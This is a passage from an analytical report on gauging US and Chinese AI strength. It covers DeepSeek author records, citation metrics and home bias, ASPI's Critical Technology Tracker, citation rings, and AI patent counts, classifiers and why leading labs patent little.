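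Some names appear to be matched to the wrong people, probably because OpenAlex merged different people's records. The list of American institutions linked to DeepSeek's authors includes Boston Children's Hospital, Creative Commons and ORCID, an organisation that issues identification numbers to researchers. The study describes Liang as moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although published biographies place both his degrees and his companies in China. It also credits a contributor named Minghua Zhang with more than a decade at Stony Brook University, where a prominent atmospheric scientist has the same name.

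Merged records would add citations, making the team look more experienced than it was. They would also help explain why the 49 authors with American affiliations seemed the most accomplished, since a record that combines two careers tends to have more institutions and more citations. But merging would make careers look more international, so it cannot explain why 111 of the 201 authors with known affiliations (145 of 271 in the 2026 update) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. The evidence that China trained much of this team at home is therefore stronger than the evidence about how distinguished its members were.

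### What lab publications still reveal

Author lists can show how a lab is growing. DeepSeek labelled 105 contributors to its V2 report of May 2024 as research and engineering staff, and 148 in its V3 report of that December, a rise of about 40% in seven months. The V3 report also names 30 data annotators and 17 business and compliance staff. DeepSeek marks contributors who have left the company, which lets outsiders follow departures. These figures count only people who received credit, and a lab can change who gets credit without hiring anyone.

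Joint papers show which universities work with which companies, but they are less useful for judging who leads. *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extracts affiliations from papers at leading AI conferences. Microsoft Research Asia heads its list of companies with 612 papers, followed by Alibaba with 544, while Google has 57. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are not in the top ten. Zhejiang University and Tsinghua University lead among universities, which helps identify where companies may recruit.

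Papers can also reveal a lab's research direction before its products do. DeepSeekMath, which DeepSeek posted in February 2024, introduced a method of training a model by rewarding better answers. DeepSeek used that method to train R1, which it released 11 months later. In May 2023 OpenAI published research on rewarding each correct step in a model's mathematical reasoning, 16 months before it released o1. OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained o1, so the connection is plausible but unconfirmed. Both papers were easy to find, but a reader at the time would have had to guess which of many published ideas would matter.

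## Citation measures

Paper counts give a forgotten workshop paper the same weight as one whose method every lab uses. Analysts try to correct this by counting how often later papers cite each paper. A citation is evidence that another author thought the paper worth mentioning. That author may have built on it, compared results with it, disagreed with it, or known the people who wrote it.

### The main measures

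The measures below use these quantities. P is the number of papers a country published, and C is the number of citations they received. For a single paper, c is the number of citations it received, and e is the world average for papers in the same field and year. T is the number of the country's papers among the most-cited 10% of their field and year, and W is the number of these top-10% papers worldwide.

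| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Citations per paper | C ÷ P |
| Normalised impact | The average of c ÷ e over all the country's papers |
| Top-10% rate | T ÷ P |
| Share of the world's top 10% | T ÷ W |
| Top-100 count | How many of the 100 most-cited papers have an author in the country |

Citations per paper is the simplest measure, but it favours countries whose papers are older. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, collected 3.75 million articles published in leading journals between 2000 and 2021. American articles averaged 71.4 citations, the most of any country, while Chinese articles averaged 39.7, which ranked 14th. China's share of these articles rose from 1.1% to 25.8% over the period, so the typical Chinese article was newer and had had less time to be cited. A few heavily cited papers also raise the average, so the sample's mean was 54 citations but its median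 was 27.

Normalised impact removes the effect of age by comparing each paper with others from its field and year. A 2024 paper with 10 citations scores 2 if the average is 5, while a 2019 paper with 30 citations scores 0.75 if the average is 40. The result depends on how broadly the analyst defines the field. If AI papers attract more citations than other computer science papers, a country that specialises in AI will score well against a computer science average even if it is no better at AI than its rivals.

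Countries can rank in opposite orders on their share of the world's top-10% most-cited papers and on their rate, the percentage of their own papers that reach the top 10%. If one country publishes 1,000 papers with 100 in the top 10%, and another publishes 200 with 40, the first has the larger share but the second has twice the rate (20% against 10%). The best-known ranking of countries by technology uses the share, which, unlike the rate, favors countries that publish more papers.

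### From citation shares to technology leads

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank partly funded by the Australian government, launched its Critical Technology Tracker in 2023. According to ASPI's *Methodology*, ASPI searches Web of Science for papers on each technology and keeps the 10% with the most citations in each year. It uses fractional counting, dividing the credit for each paper among its authors and then dividing each author's share among that author's institutions. An author with posts in two countries therefore brings each country a tenth of a credit on a five-author paper. ASPI adds up five years of credits and ranks the country with the largest share as the leader in that technology.

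ASPI also rates the risk that the leading country will gain a monopoly. The rating is high if that country has at least three times the runner-up's share and at least eight of the world's top ten institutions. ASPI uses "monopoly" to mean a concentration of expertise that could later produce dominance in military or industrial technology. The word is misleading for published research, which anyone can read.

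ASPI published these shares for AI fields in 2024, covering papers from 2019 to 2023:

| Technology | Leader | Leader's share | Runner-up's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | China | 36.5% | 15.4% |
| Advanced data analytics | China | 33.2% | 14.4% |
| Adversarial AI | China | 31.1% | 19.5% |
| AI algorithms and hardware accelerators | China | 30.9% | 14.0% |
| Natural language processing | United States | 24.8% | 24.1% |

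China's position has strengthened since then. *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025), published on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist, added generative AI and computer vision in December 2025 and rated both at high risk of a Chinese monopoly. The 2026 update, covering 2021 to 2025, puts China first in 69 of 74 technologies. *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* reports that China has now passed the United States in natural language processing, and that four AI technologies are rated high risk, including machine learning and advanced data analytics.

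The change of leader in natural language processing is small. ASPI found at most 1,085 highly cited papers a year in that field between 2003 and 2023, so the American lead of 0.7 percentage points over five years amounted to no more than about 40 papers. The latest window also replaces 2020 with 2025, whose papers have had the least time to collect citations. China's lead in machine learning is far too large for these effects to explain.

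China's large lead in highly cited papers has not so far produced a lead in models. By ASPI's count, China overtook the United States in the annual number of highly cited machine learning papers in 2017, and in generative AI it has at least three times as many highly cited papers as any other country. Its best models still trailed American ones at the end of 2025. ASPI calls its measure a leading indicator of future capability but doesn't specify how many years ahead, so these results cannot refute that claim. They do show that either the delay is long or something other than research, such as access to chips, determines who builds the strongest models.

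ASPI's *Our Reports* acknowledges that highly cited research does not give a full picture of a country's current competitiveness. Others have dropped this qualification. Information Age's *China now leads 90pc of critical tech research* describes ASPI's tracker as a ranking of countries' competitiveness. ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, uses the tracker's shares in a 2025 report with a stronger claim in its title, *How China Is Outperforming the United States in Critical Technologies*.

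Zhang (2023), an innovation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, criticised the tracker, arguing that research output does not necessarily reflect the ability to innovate. She said Chinese universities turn less than 4% of their research into industrial innovation. She also objected that ASPI counts self-citations, which favour large organisations, and gives too little weight to the standing of journals and authors. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times accuse ASPI of promoting a "China threat" narrative to justify military spending, but this accusation does not challenge ASPI's figures.

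ASPI accepts that professional networks can inflate citations, and says this is one reason it chose Web of Science, which selects its journals strictly, and left out the Chinese Science Citation Database. It also keeps its search terms secret to make the results harder to manipulate, but this prevents outsiders from checking which papers it counts as machine learning. Its search found 953,699 machine learning papers over 21 years, compared with 4,082 on AI algorithms and hardware accelerators. A category that large probably includes many papers that apply machine learning to medicine or engineering, which are weak evidence of who can train a frontier model.

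However, ASPI's own data on researchers show that the United States employs the largest share of those who wrote the most-cited 10% of papers across all the tracked technologies, The Strategist reported in 2025. This analysis covers only researchers with an ORCID profile, an online record that they create voluntarily, so it may miss more people in some countries than in others.

### The 100 most-cited papers

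A list of each year's 100 most-cited AI papers is much more selective than the top 10%. In Stanford HAI's lists, the United States still has the most papers, but its lead has shrunk from 31 papers to five.

| Year of publication | United States | China | Credits shared by the ten places listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 | 33 | 144 |
| 2022 | 58 | 34 | 128 |
| 2023 | 50 | 34 | 119 |
| 2024 | 46 | 41 | 155 |

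The last column sums the counts Stanford HAI shows, and it exceeds 100 because Stanford HAI uses full counting, which credits a paper to every country represented among its authors. These shared credits rose sharply in 2024, when Australia's count jumped from two papers to 14. A handful of papers with authors in many countries could produce such a jump. China gained seven papers that year, but its share of the listed credits fell from about 29% to 26%, while the American share fell from 42% to 30%. China's gain may therefore partly reflect more international co-authorship.

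The lists for recent years also keep changing because citations take time to accumulate. By early 2026, a paper from January 2024 had been out for about two years, and a paper from December 2024 for little more than one. Papers near the bottom of the list can drop out as papers that gather citations more slowly overtake them. The American decline from 64 to 50 between 2021 and 2023 is more reliable than the 2024 figures because the older papers have had longer to accumulate citations.

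### Home bias

Researchers tend to cite work from their own country more than a neutral benchmark predicts, a tendency known as home bias. If this bias is stronger in one country than in others, that country's citation totals overstate how much the rest of the world uses its research. Choosing the benchmark is difficult because a country that writes a quarter of the world's papers would receive about a quarter of its citations from home even if researchers ignored where papers came from.

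Qiu and colleagues take this expected share directly from the number of papers:

home bias = (home citations ÷ all citations received) − (the country's papers ÷ the world's papers)

China received 57.2% of its citations from Chinese papers and wrote about 14.9% of the world's papers, which gives a home bias of 42.3 percentage points, by far the largest of any major country. The American figures are 37.1% and 21.2%, for a home bias of 15.9 points. China also had the largest home bias in 18 of 20 scientific fields, including computer science, and the gap remained after Qiu and colleagues allowed for distance and language. China's home bias in trade was among the lowest, so they suspect that something in the Chinese research system explains the citation bias.

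They then scale down each country's home citations to the number the benchmark predicts, which is the same as multiplying its total citations by one minus its home bias. This reduces China's citations from 16.9 million to about 9.8 million and American citations from 81 million to about 68 million. China falls from second place to fourth, behind the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany.

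Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, reach a different conclusion. They built a network of more than 44 million papers and 1.8 billion citations, then randomly rewired the links while preserving each paper's reference and citation counts and the publication years at both ends of each link. The rewired network gives the rate at which papers would cite their own country if nationality played no role. They divide the actual rate by this expected rate, so a ratio of 1 means no home bias.

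China's actual home citation rate is above 50% and still rising, but the expected rate has risen too, because China now writes so many of the citing papers. Deng and colleagues compare China with the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and India. China's ratio of actual to expected home citations remains above 1, but it is comparatively low among the five countries and has been falling. They conclude that China's home bias is modest and shrinking.

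### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because Qiu and colleagues subtract the expected share, while Deng and colleagues divide by it. The table applies both methods to Qiu's figures. The paper shares and the last two columns are calculated from the published numbers.

| Country | Citations from home | Share of world papers | Difference (points) | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
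| China | 57.2% | 14.9% | 42.3 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| United States | 37.1% | 21.2% | 15.9 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| India | 26.8% | 3.6% | 23.2 | 7.4 | 9.8 |

China has the largest difference, but India has the largest ratio, at nearly twice China's. Both measures have an upper limit that depends on a country's share of papers. A country that writes 3.6% of papers can reach a ratio of 28 if all its citations come from home, while a country that writes 25% can reach no more than 4. As a country's share of papers grows, its ratio therefore tends to fall even if its researchers don't change their habits, which weakens the claim that China's bias is shrinking. If China's share of papers rose from 3% to 25% and its share of citations from home rose from 31.5% to 65%, the difference would grow from 28.5 to 40 points, suggesting more bias, while the ratio would drop from 10.5 to 2.6, suggesting less.

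The odds ratio avoids this ceiling. It compares the number of home citations a country receives for each foreign one with the number the benchmark predicts. On this measure India is still ahead of China, and both are far above the United States.

The choice between subtracting and dividing cannot explain the whole disagreement, because on Qiu's figures China's ratio is still about twice the American one. The two studies also differ in their data and benchmarks:

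| | Qiu and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that receive citations | Articles in 461 leading journals, 2000–2021 | Articles and reviews in Web of Science, 1980–2025 |
| Country of a paper | Split among all the addresses listed | First author's first institution |
| Expected home share | Country's share of world papers | Share after random rewiring |
| Comparison | Subtraction | Division |

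Timing is probably the most important of these differences. Citations come from later papers, and China's share of world papers grew quickly, so the papers citing Chinese work were more often Chinese than an average over 22 years suggests. Deng's rewiring keeps the years fixed, which accounts for this. Qiu's overall figure does not, so it exaggerates China's bias. But to change the ranking by difference, the error would have to be large enough that China's expected home share was about 41% instead of 14.9%. Even in 2021, China accounted for only 25.8% of the articles in Qiu's leading journals.

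The rewiring in Deng's benchmark ignores field, so a Chinese materials scientist who cites the leading work in a speciality that China dominates appears biased. Assigning each paper to the first author's country also hides international collaboration. Deng and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Their separate measure of how often a country's papers cite domestic work understates any home bias, because each paper keeps all the citations it received, so a surplus of home citations raises the expected rate.

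Qiu's result suggests that China's citation total depends on domestic readers far more than the American total does. Deng's suggests that much of this dependence follows from China's size, so a high share of domestic citations is, by itself, poor evidence that Chinese researchers favour one another. Neither study shows how good Chinese research is. Removing domestic citations can also overcorrect, because foreign citations are biased too. Earlier work that Deng and colleagues review found that American researchers cite Chinese papers less than comparable papers from elsewhere, and that every country cites American papers more than expected.

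The dispute matters for ASPI's tracker, which does not adjust for home bias. Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy reported in 2022 that 62% of citations to China's most-cited 10% of papers came from within China, compared with 24% for the United States. Qiu and colleagues found a large home bias in Web of Science, the database ASPI uses, so ASPI's choice of database does not solve the problem. Adjusting for the bias would probably narrow China's leads, but by an unknown amount, because many papers would stay in the top 10% without their extra home citations.

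Neither study is specific to AI, and Qiu's sample leaves out conference papers, which carry much of the most important AI research. *Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research* (2022), by Mukund Rungta and colleagues, is closer in subject. It examined about 70,000 papers on natural language processing and found that citations differed by region even among papers from the same kind of venue and in the same subfield. It does not measure what share of each country's citations comes from within that country.

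### Citation rings

Home bias can arise without coordination because researchers tend to read work in their own language and by people they know. In a citation ring, authors or journals agree to cite one another to raise their citation counts. Authors can also buy citations. Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues created a fictional scientist and paid a vendor $300 for 50 citations, which then appeared on the scientist's Google Scholar profile. Clarivate, which owns Web of Science, removed more than 1,000 candidates from its 2023 list of highly cited researchers over suspected misconduct, including manipulated citations.

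National policy can cause similar behaviour without any secret agreement. Alberto Baccini and colleagues found that after Italy tied academic promotion to citation thresholds around 2010, the share of Italy's citations coming from within the country rose unusually fast compared with other rich countries. Qiu and colleagues discuss a nanotechnology study by Li Tang and colleagues, which found more citation within the same institution and country in China than elsewhere. Tang and colleagues speculated that Chinese scholars cite colleagues and senior figures who may later judge their grants and promotions.

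A similar problem occurs in computer science peer review. In 2021, Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, described groups of authors who had arranged to review and approve one another's conference submissions. Such rings raise citations indirectly, because papers at leading conferences attract more readers.

Citation rings distort top-10% measures more than top-100 lists. A paper needs far more citations to enter the year's top 100 than most rings could supply. The threshold for the top 10% is much lower, especially for recent papers. ASPI includes every paper tied at the cut-off, which puts 11.6% of adversarial AI papers in its "top 10%" and suggests that many papers have the same low number of citations. A few extra citations could move many such papers into the top 10%. We have no good estimate of how many AI papers benefit in this way, so rings are a reason to distrust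 small leads but can't be assumed to explain large ones.

### What citations miss

Nobody can cite a method that a lab keeps secret. As industry's share of the most-cited papers shrinks, citation measures increasingly reflect the research that labs are willing to share. Citations also go to whoever published an idea, even if someone else gained more from it. Every citation to the transformer paper still counts for Google, although OpenAI built ChatGPT on the same design.

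Releasing a model's weights can raise its citations regardless of its capability. Researchers can modify an open-weight model and study its internal workings, whereas they can only send questions to a closed one. They normally cite the open model's technical report when they do this work, so open-weight developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek may receive more citations than a closed lab with a stronger model. ASPI's tracker misses most of these reports because it uses Web of Science's main collection, which leaves out preprints. Stanford HAI's lists can include them.

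A country can also appear to be declining in research when its companies publish less. ASPI names Google as the leading institution in natural language processing from 2003 to 2023. Google began to limit what its researchers published in 2023, and the United States lost first place in the field in the window ending in 2025. Chinese research grew over the same period, which may explain the whole change. But the margin was only about 40 papers, so the United States might still be ahead if Google's researchers had kept publishing as before.

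## Patent measures

A company that stops publishing papers may still file patents. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years from filing, in return for a public description of how the invention works. Patent counts could therefore show industrial research that paper and citation counts miss, but only the part that companies choose to patent, and only after a delay.

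### From filing to citation

Google's patent on the transformer shows how far patent records can lag behind an invention. Google filed its first application in May 2017 and posted the research paper that June. The US patent office published the application in November 2018 and granted the patent in October 2019. OpenAI released its first GPT model, which uses the transformer, in June 2018, so a competitor had built on the invention five months before the patent application became public.

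| Step | Usual timing |
|---|---|
| Filing | The start; only the applicant and the office know of it |
| Publication | 18 months after the first filing in most offices |
| Grant | A little over two years after filing in the United States; about 16 months of examination in China |
| First citation by a later patent | Two to three years after publication for most AI patents |

Added together, these steps put the first citation three and a half to four and a half years after filing. A patent application filed on the day OpenAI released GPT-4, in March 2023, would probably receive its first citation between September 2026 and September 2027. The wait can be shorter for Chinese applicants, who can ask for early publication, and longer for American applicants who do not seek protection abroad, who can keep an application private until the office grants it.

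The choice of date also affects the trend. The Emerging Technology Observatory dates each patent by the year of its first application anywhere. It warns that its last several years are incomplete because some offices take years to release their data, so an apparent fall in recent filings may only reflect missing data. Stanford HAI counts patents by the year of grant, which avoids this problem but dates each invention about two years late. Grant counts also depend on how many applications offices receive and how quickly they process them. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) finds that American AI grants have fallen since 2020, but so have American grants in other fields, so the fall is weak evidence of a decline in AI research.

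### What counts as one patent

An application is a request for a patent, and a grant is an office's approval of that request. A patent is valid only where the office that granted it has authority, so an inventor who wants protection in the United States, Europe and China needs a patent from each office. A patent family groups all the filings that cover the same invention. If a company applies in all three places and wins two grants, an analyst could count three applications, two grants or one family. The Emerging Technology Observatory would count this as one family, and treats a family as granted if any office has approved it.

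Grants are harder to inflate than applications because an examiner has to approve them, but some examiners are more lenient than others. Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, calculate how often each Chinese examiner has approved patents outside AI. Firms that happen to get more lenient examiners receive more AI patents, so two firms with equally good inventions can have different patent counts.

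China also grants utility models, which are cheaper, shorter-lived rights that its patent office does not examine for inventiveness. Fang and colleagues exclude them and find that AI made up a similar share of grants in both countries in 2023, at 20.5% in China and 21.2% in the United States. *Owning the Intelligence* (Santarlasci, Rungi and colleagues, 2025) finds a much larger gap, with AI making up about 2% of Chinese patents and 9% of American ones between 2010 and 2023. It compares China's AI patents with 14.7 million patents of all types, a total so large that it probably includes utility models. The two studies also define AI differently.

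Patents are often granted outside the inventor's country. About half of the applications filed in the United States come from overseas, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory, which credits each patent family to the office that received the first filing. Fang and colleagues also count by office, so their 2023 totals of 183,302 Chinese and 48,197 American grants show where owners wanted protection. Five of the ten largest holders of American AI patents in their data are Japanese or Korean (Canon, Samsung, Sony, Fujitsu and Toshiba). Stanford HAI's charts list the European Patent Office alongside countries, which suggests that its national figures are also counted by office.

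Santarlasci and colleagues link patents both to the companies that applied for them and to their parent companies. Patents from a European subsidiary of an American firm count for Europe by applicant and for the United States by parent company. By applicant, the Cayman Islands have 1,753 AI patents, more than Israel, presumably because companies register there for tax reasons.

### Deciding which patents are about AI

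Neither the US nor the Chinese patent office has an official category for AI patents, so analysts have to classify them. The US office released a dataset for this purpose in 2021. *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update* (Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues, 2025) explains how the office's researchers built it. They collected "seed" patents that several classification systems agreed were about AI, and "anti-seed" patents with no close links to the seeds, then trained a classifier to separate the two groups. On a separate set of 368 patents, the classifier reached 40.5% precision and 37.5% recall.

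Fang and colleagues trained a newer language model on the same seeds and anti-seeds and report 97.0% precision and 91.3% recall. The table applies both sets of rates to a hypothetical collection containing 1,000 true AI patents.

| | US patent office, 2021 | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents found | 375 | 913 |
| AI patents missed | 625 | 87 |
| Other patents wrongly flagged | 551 | 28 |
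| Total flagged as AI | 926 | 941 |

Both totals are close to 1,000, although most of the patents the older classifier flags are unrelated to AI. Recall times the number of true AI patents equals precision times the number flagged, so the total is right whenever precision and recall are equal. A national total can therefore be accurate even if most of the patents counted are not AI patents. The errors matter much more when an analyst uses the list to rank companies, trace citations or study a particular technology.

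The two classifiers were also tested on different kinds of patents. The US patent office tested its classifier on 368 patents drawn at random from outside the training data and labelled by examiners. Fang and colleagues tested theirs on seeds and anti-seeds held back from training. *Automated Neural Patent Landscaping in the Small Data Regime* (2024) describes these as "easy" examples because the anti-seeds are so unlike AI patents. On the random sample, even the examiners reached only 34.8% precision and 81.6% recall, so a classifier is unlikely to score 97% on it.

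Fang and colleagues also give evidence that their classifier is better than the 2021 one. Compared with patents that only the 2021 classifier flags, those that only theirs flags have stronger citation links to the patents both flag, and mostly use more similar vocabulary. They checked Chinese patents indirectly too, by comparing their citations and wording with those of American AI patents. The results suggest the classifier works on Chinese patents, but do not give its precision or recall for them. If those rates differ between countries, so does the error in each country's total.

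The US patent office has since improved its AI classifier, but borderline cases remain difficult. Pairolero and colleagues examined documents on which the old and new versions disagreed. The new version reached 68% precision and 79% recall, against 50% and 21% for the old one, though these overall figures rest on only 30 documents. Three reviewers also each read 100 patents that only the new version had flagged, and judged between 20% and 59% of them to be AI. Many patents describe software that receives data and acts on it, and reviewers disagree about when such software counts as AI.

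These differences produce very different totals. Georgetown's CSET, which uses keywords and patent classes, found just over 10,000 AI patents and about 65,000 applications worldwide for 2020. For the same year, the US patent office's first dataset, which uses a threshold chosen to balance precision and recall, contains nearly 150,000 American patents and applications. Fang and colleagues count about 231,000 AI grants in China and the United States in 2023, nearly twice the worldwide total implied by Stanford HAI's figures. OECD's *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* (2025) offers analysts who rely on keywords and patent classes a method that is easy to update as new techniques such as generative AI appear.

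Even a perfect classifier would count many inventions that provide little information about frontier models. In Fang's data, the largest category in both countries is planning, which covers systems that work out how to reach a goal. Natural language processing, the category closest to chatbots, is the smallest of the seven. Banner Witcoff's *Patent Protection for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a guide from an American law firm, describes improvements to AI itself as the rarest type of AI-related invention. Most of the others apply AI to something else.

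### National totals and citations

Patent offices granted 131,121 AI patents in 2024, up from 3,866 in 2010, according to Stanford HAI. China accounted for 74.2% of them and the United States for 12.1%. In 2015 the American share was 42.8% and the Chinese share less than 20%. Stanford HAI reports the American total for 2024 as 15,290 in its text and about 15,920 in its chart. Only the second number fits the 12.1% share, so the first probably has two digits swapped.

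Citations give the opposite ranking. From 2010 to 2024, American AI patents received 51.9% of all forward citations, and Chinese ones received 29.8%. Stanford HAI also estimates that 19% of American AI patents have no citations ten years after publication, compared with 44% of Chinese ones. The estimate uses a survival method to account for newer patents having had less time to be cited, so China's recent growth should not by itself explain the difference.

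Much of China's citation total comes from within China. Santarlasci and colleagues count citations among five large economies for 2010 to 2023. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from their figures.

| Economy | AI patents | Citations from home | Citations from the other four | Foreign citations per patent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80,371 | 759,316 | 282,701 | 3.5 |
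| China | 220,463 | 590,617 | 43,552 | 0.2 |
| Japan | 36,436 | 77,276 | 120,943 | 3.3 |
| South Korea | 38,054 | 48,517 | 70,612 | 1.9 |
| European Union | 16,689 | 19,498 | 99,563 | 6.0 |

Chinese patents receive few foreign citations, even after allowing for the home bias found in citations of papers. Language may explain part of this, since foreign applicants and examiners find Chinese documents harder to search. American law also requires applicants to disclose relevant earlier inventions they know of, so American patents cite many references, often to other American patents. The citation gap is therefore an unreliable measure of quality, though it is too large to dismiss.

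Chinese patents cite American ones about five times as often as American patents cite Chinese ones (137,950 citations against 26,331). Stanford HAI's report states the opposite, that American filings often cite Chinese patents and Chinese filings rarely cite American ones. Fang and colleagues support the citation counts. After adjusting for the number of patents available to cite, they find that Chinese AI patents rely on American technology more heavily than other Chinese patents do, while American AI patents cite Chinese work less than other American patents do.

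Europe looks stronger on patent citations than on patent counts. The European Union has less than half as many AI patents as South Korea but receives almost the same number of citations, most of them from abroad. Its patents also receive their first citation slightly sooner than Japan's, and a similar share stay uncited. Santarlasci and colleagues interpret this as a sign of high quality. But a small economy tends to get most of its citations from abroad. Manufacturers also produce almost half of Europe's AI patents, compared with 23% worldwide, and Philips, Europe's largest holder, ranks 60th in the world. The figures are better evidence of good industrial research than of an ability to train frontier models.

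Citations are also an uncertain guide to patent quality in general. In 2021, Kyle Higham and colleagues compared common measures of patent quality, including citations, renewals and stock-market reactions, and found that the measures often gave conflicting results.

### What stock markets say about patent value

Investors may know more about a patent's commercial value than a citation count can show. In 2017, Leonid Kogan and colleagues developed a way to estimate that value from share prices. They measure how far a company's share price moves, relative to the market, in the few days after the patent office announces a grant, and use a statistical model to estimate how much of the movement came from the patent rather than noise. They then multiply that part by the company's market value, divide the result among the patents granted to the company that day, and adjust for investors already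 expecting some applications to succeed.

Fang and colleagues use Kogan's estimates of the value of American patents and apply the same method to companies listed in China. In both countries, the average AI patent is worth more than the average non-AI patent in every category they examine. The American premium is especially large in machine learning, planning and natural language processing. In China it is largest in natural language processing, knowledge processing and vision. Average values are lower in China, partly because Chinese listed companies are smaller.

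The same share price reaction to a patent grant produces a larger estimate for a company with a higher market value, so some of the AI premium may come from AI patents belonging to larger firms. The method also excludes universities and private companies, which have no share price. Educational institutions hold 18% of the world's AI patents, according to Santarlasci and colleagues, and several Chinese universities are among the 20 largest holders. OpenAI and Anthropic would not have appeared in the American data, since neither had listed its shares.

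### Subsidies and targets

Chinese governments have given inventors several reasons to file patents with little technical value. Around 1999, local governments began to refund application fees and pay rewards for granted patents. The national plan for 2011 to 2015 set a target of 3.3 invention patents per 10,000 people, and the next plan set a target of 12. A company can also use patents to qualify as a "high-tech enterprise", which lowers its corporate tax rate from 25% to 15%.

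Jianwei Dang and Kazuyuki Motohashi estimated in 2015 that subsidies had increased Chinese patent counts by more than 30%, and found that some programmes encouraged patents with narrower claims, which are easier to get past an examiner but provide less protection. They also found that patent counts rose with companies' research spending, so the counts were still useful, though subsidies had made them noisier.

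China's government has since tried to correct the problem. In January 2021, the patent office ordered local governments to end subsidies for applications by that June and to phase out subsidies for grants by 2025. It identified more than 800,000 "abnormal" applications that year, such as those for copied or fabricated inventions, and pressed applicants to withdraw them. The national five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 replaced the target for all invention patents with one for "high-value" patents, which include patents in strategic industries and patents with protection abroad.

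Most AI patents China granted in 2024 probably came from applications filed after June 2021, so application subsidies cannot explain much of its 74.2% share. Grant subsidies, tax benefits and promotion rules for academics may still have contributed. Officials now reward high-value patents, which also gives companies a reason to make ordinary inventions fit that category.

Fang and colleagues argue that the stock-market premium is hard to reconcile with the claim that Chinese firms patent mainly to collect subsidies. The premium is reasonable evidence that listed companies' AI patents are more valuable than their other patents. It does not show that either group has much value, because Kogan's method assumes that no patent has a negative value and therefore gives even a worthless patent a positive estimate.

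Fang and colleagues also defend patents held by state-owned companies and research institutions, on the grounds that private Chinese firms cite them. These citations do show that some state-sector patents have value, but private firms favour patents from other private firms. Fang and colleagues calculate how often private firms cite each type of owner relative to its share of patents, and scale the results to add up to one. State-owned companies score 0.321, research institutions 0.212 and private firms 0.467. They add the first two scores to get 0.533 and conclude that private firms build more on the state sector than on one another. But a firm with no preference would give each of the three types a score of 0.333, so the two state groups would have a combined score of 0.667, which is higher than the actual 0.533.

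### Patents at the leading labs

If patents identified frontier capability, the companies with the strongest models should hold many of them. The table compares three counts. Santarlasci and colleagues count the AI patents granted to each applicant between 2010 and 2023. WIPO's 2024 report on generative AI counts patent families published between 2014 and 2023 and lists the ten largest holders. Stanford HAI counts the notable models each company released in 2025. A "below" figure means the company is outside the published ranking, so its total must be lower than the last listed company's.

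| Company | AI patents granted | Generative AI patent families | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 9,138 | 601 | Not listed |
| Tencent | 4,580 | 2,074 | Not listed |
| Baidu | 4,372 | 1,234 | 1 |
| Google | 3,331 | 443 | 12 |
| Ping An | 2,177 | 1,564 | Not listed |
| OpenAI | Below 1,679 | Below 377 | 19 |
| Anthropic | Below 1,679 | Below 377 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | Below 1,679 | Below 377 | 4 |
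| Moonshot | Below 1,679 | Below 377 | 3 |

The companies in the table with the most patents are mostly not those with the most notable models. Ping An, an insurance group, has more than three times as many generative AI patent families as Google's parent company. Google is the only company in the table with both a large patent portfolio and frontier models. The comparison is unfair to DeepSeek and Moonshot, which were founded in 2023, because most applications from their first year would still have been unpublished when the patent data ended. It is fairer to OpenAI, which had existed for eight years.

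The counts also depend on how companies file. Santarlasci and colleagues list a second Baidu company with 1,940 patents, and adding it would put Baidu ahead of Tencent. Google DeepMind has filed many patents under its own name, so Google's total is probably too low. IBM's position partly reflects its long-standing policy of patenting heavily and earning money from licences. A change in filing policy can also look like a decline in research. IBM decided in 2020 to file fewer patents, and in 2022 it lost first place in the annual ranking of American patent recipients after 29 years.

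WIPO's report also shows that patents lag behind changes in technology. It counts about 9,700 patent families on generative adversarial networks, an older technique used mainly to create images, and about 1,300 on large language models. China accounts for more than 38,000 of the report's 54,000 families, about six times the American total, although the United States led in language models throughout the period.

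Chen and colleagues measure a company's AI capability by its stock of AI patents, reducing the value of older patents by 15% a year. This may be a reasonable way to compare AI adoption among ordinary Chinese companies, which is what their study examines. But it would probably have given OpenAI a score of about zero when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, because WIPO found that OpenAI did not appear to have filed patents on its research before early 2023.

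### Why labs patent so little

A lab that wants to protect a training method can patent it or keep it as a trade secret. To get a patent, the lab must describe the method well enough for a specialist to reproduce it, and the method is protected only in countries where the lab holds a patent. A trade secret does not expire, but it offers no protection against a competitor who discovers the method independently.

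Training methods suit secrecy because they are hard to observe. A company trains its models inside its own data centres, and the finished model rarely reveals exactly how the company made it. If a competitor copied a patented training method, the owner might never find out, so the patent would give competitors the instructions without giving the owner a practical way to stop them. In a white paper on AI patents, the Intellectual Property Owners Association (2022), an American trade group, advises companies on whether to patent inventions or keep them secret. It discusses features that people can see when a product runs and features that competitors are likely to describe in public documents.

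OpenAI's first patents, granted in early 2024, partly fit this pattern. Some cover features that users can see, such as inserting text into an existing passage or connecting a language model to other software. Another covers a method of training a model to use a computer by learning from video, but OpenAI had already published that research in 2022, so patenting it revealed no secret.

Companies also file patents defensively, so that they can threaten to countersue a rival or trade licences with it. OpenAI pledged in 2024 to use its patents only defensively, as long as others did not threaten or harm it or its users. A defensive portfolio has to be large enough to discourage lawsuits, so its size depends on the legal threats a company expects as well as on its research. A lab such as DeepSeek can also protect its freedom to use a method by describing it in a technical report, because nobody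 else can validly patent a method once it is public.

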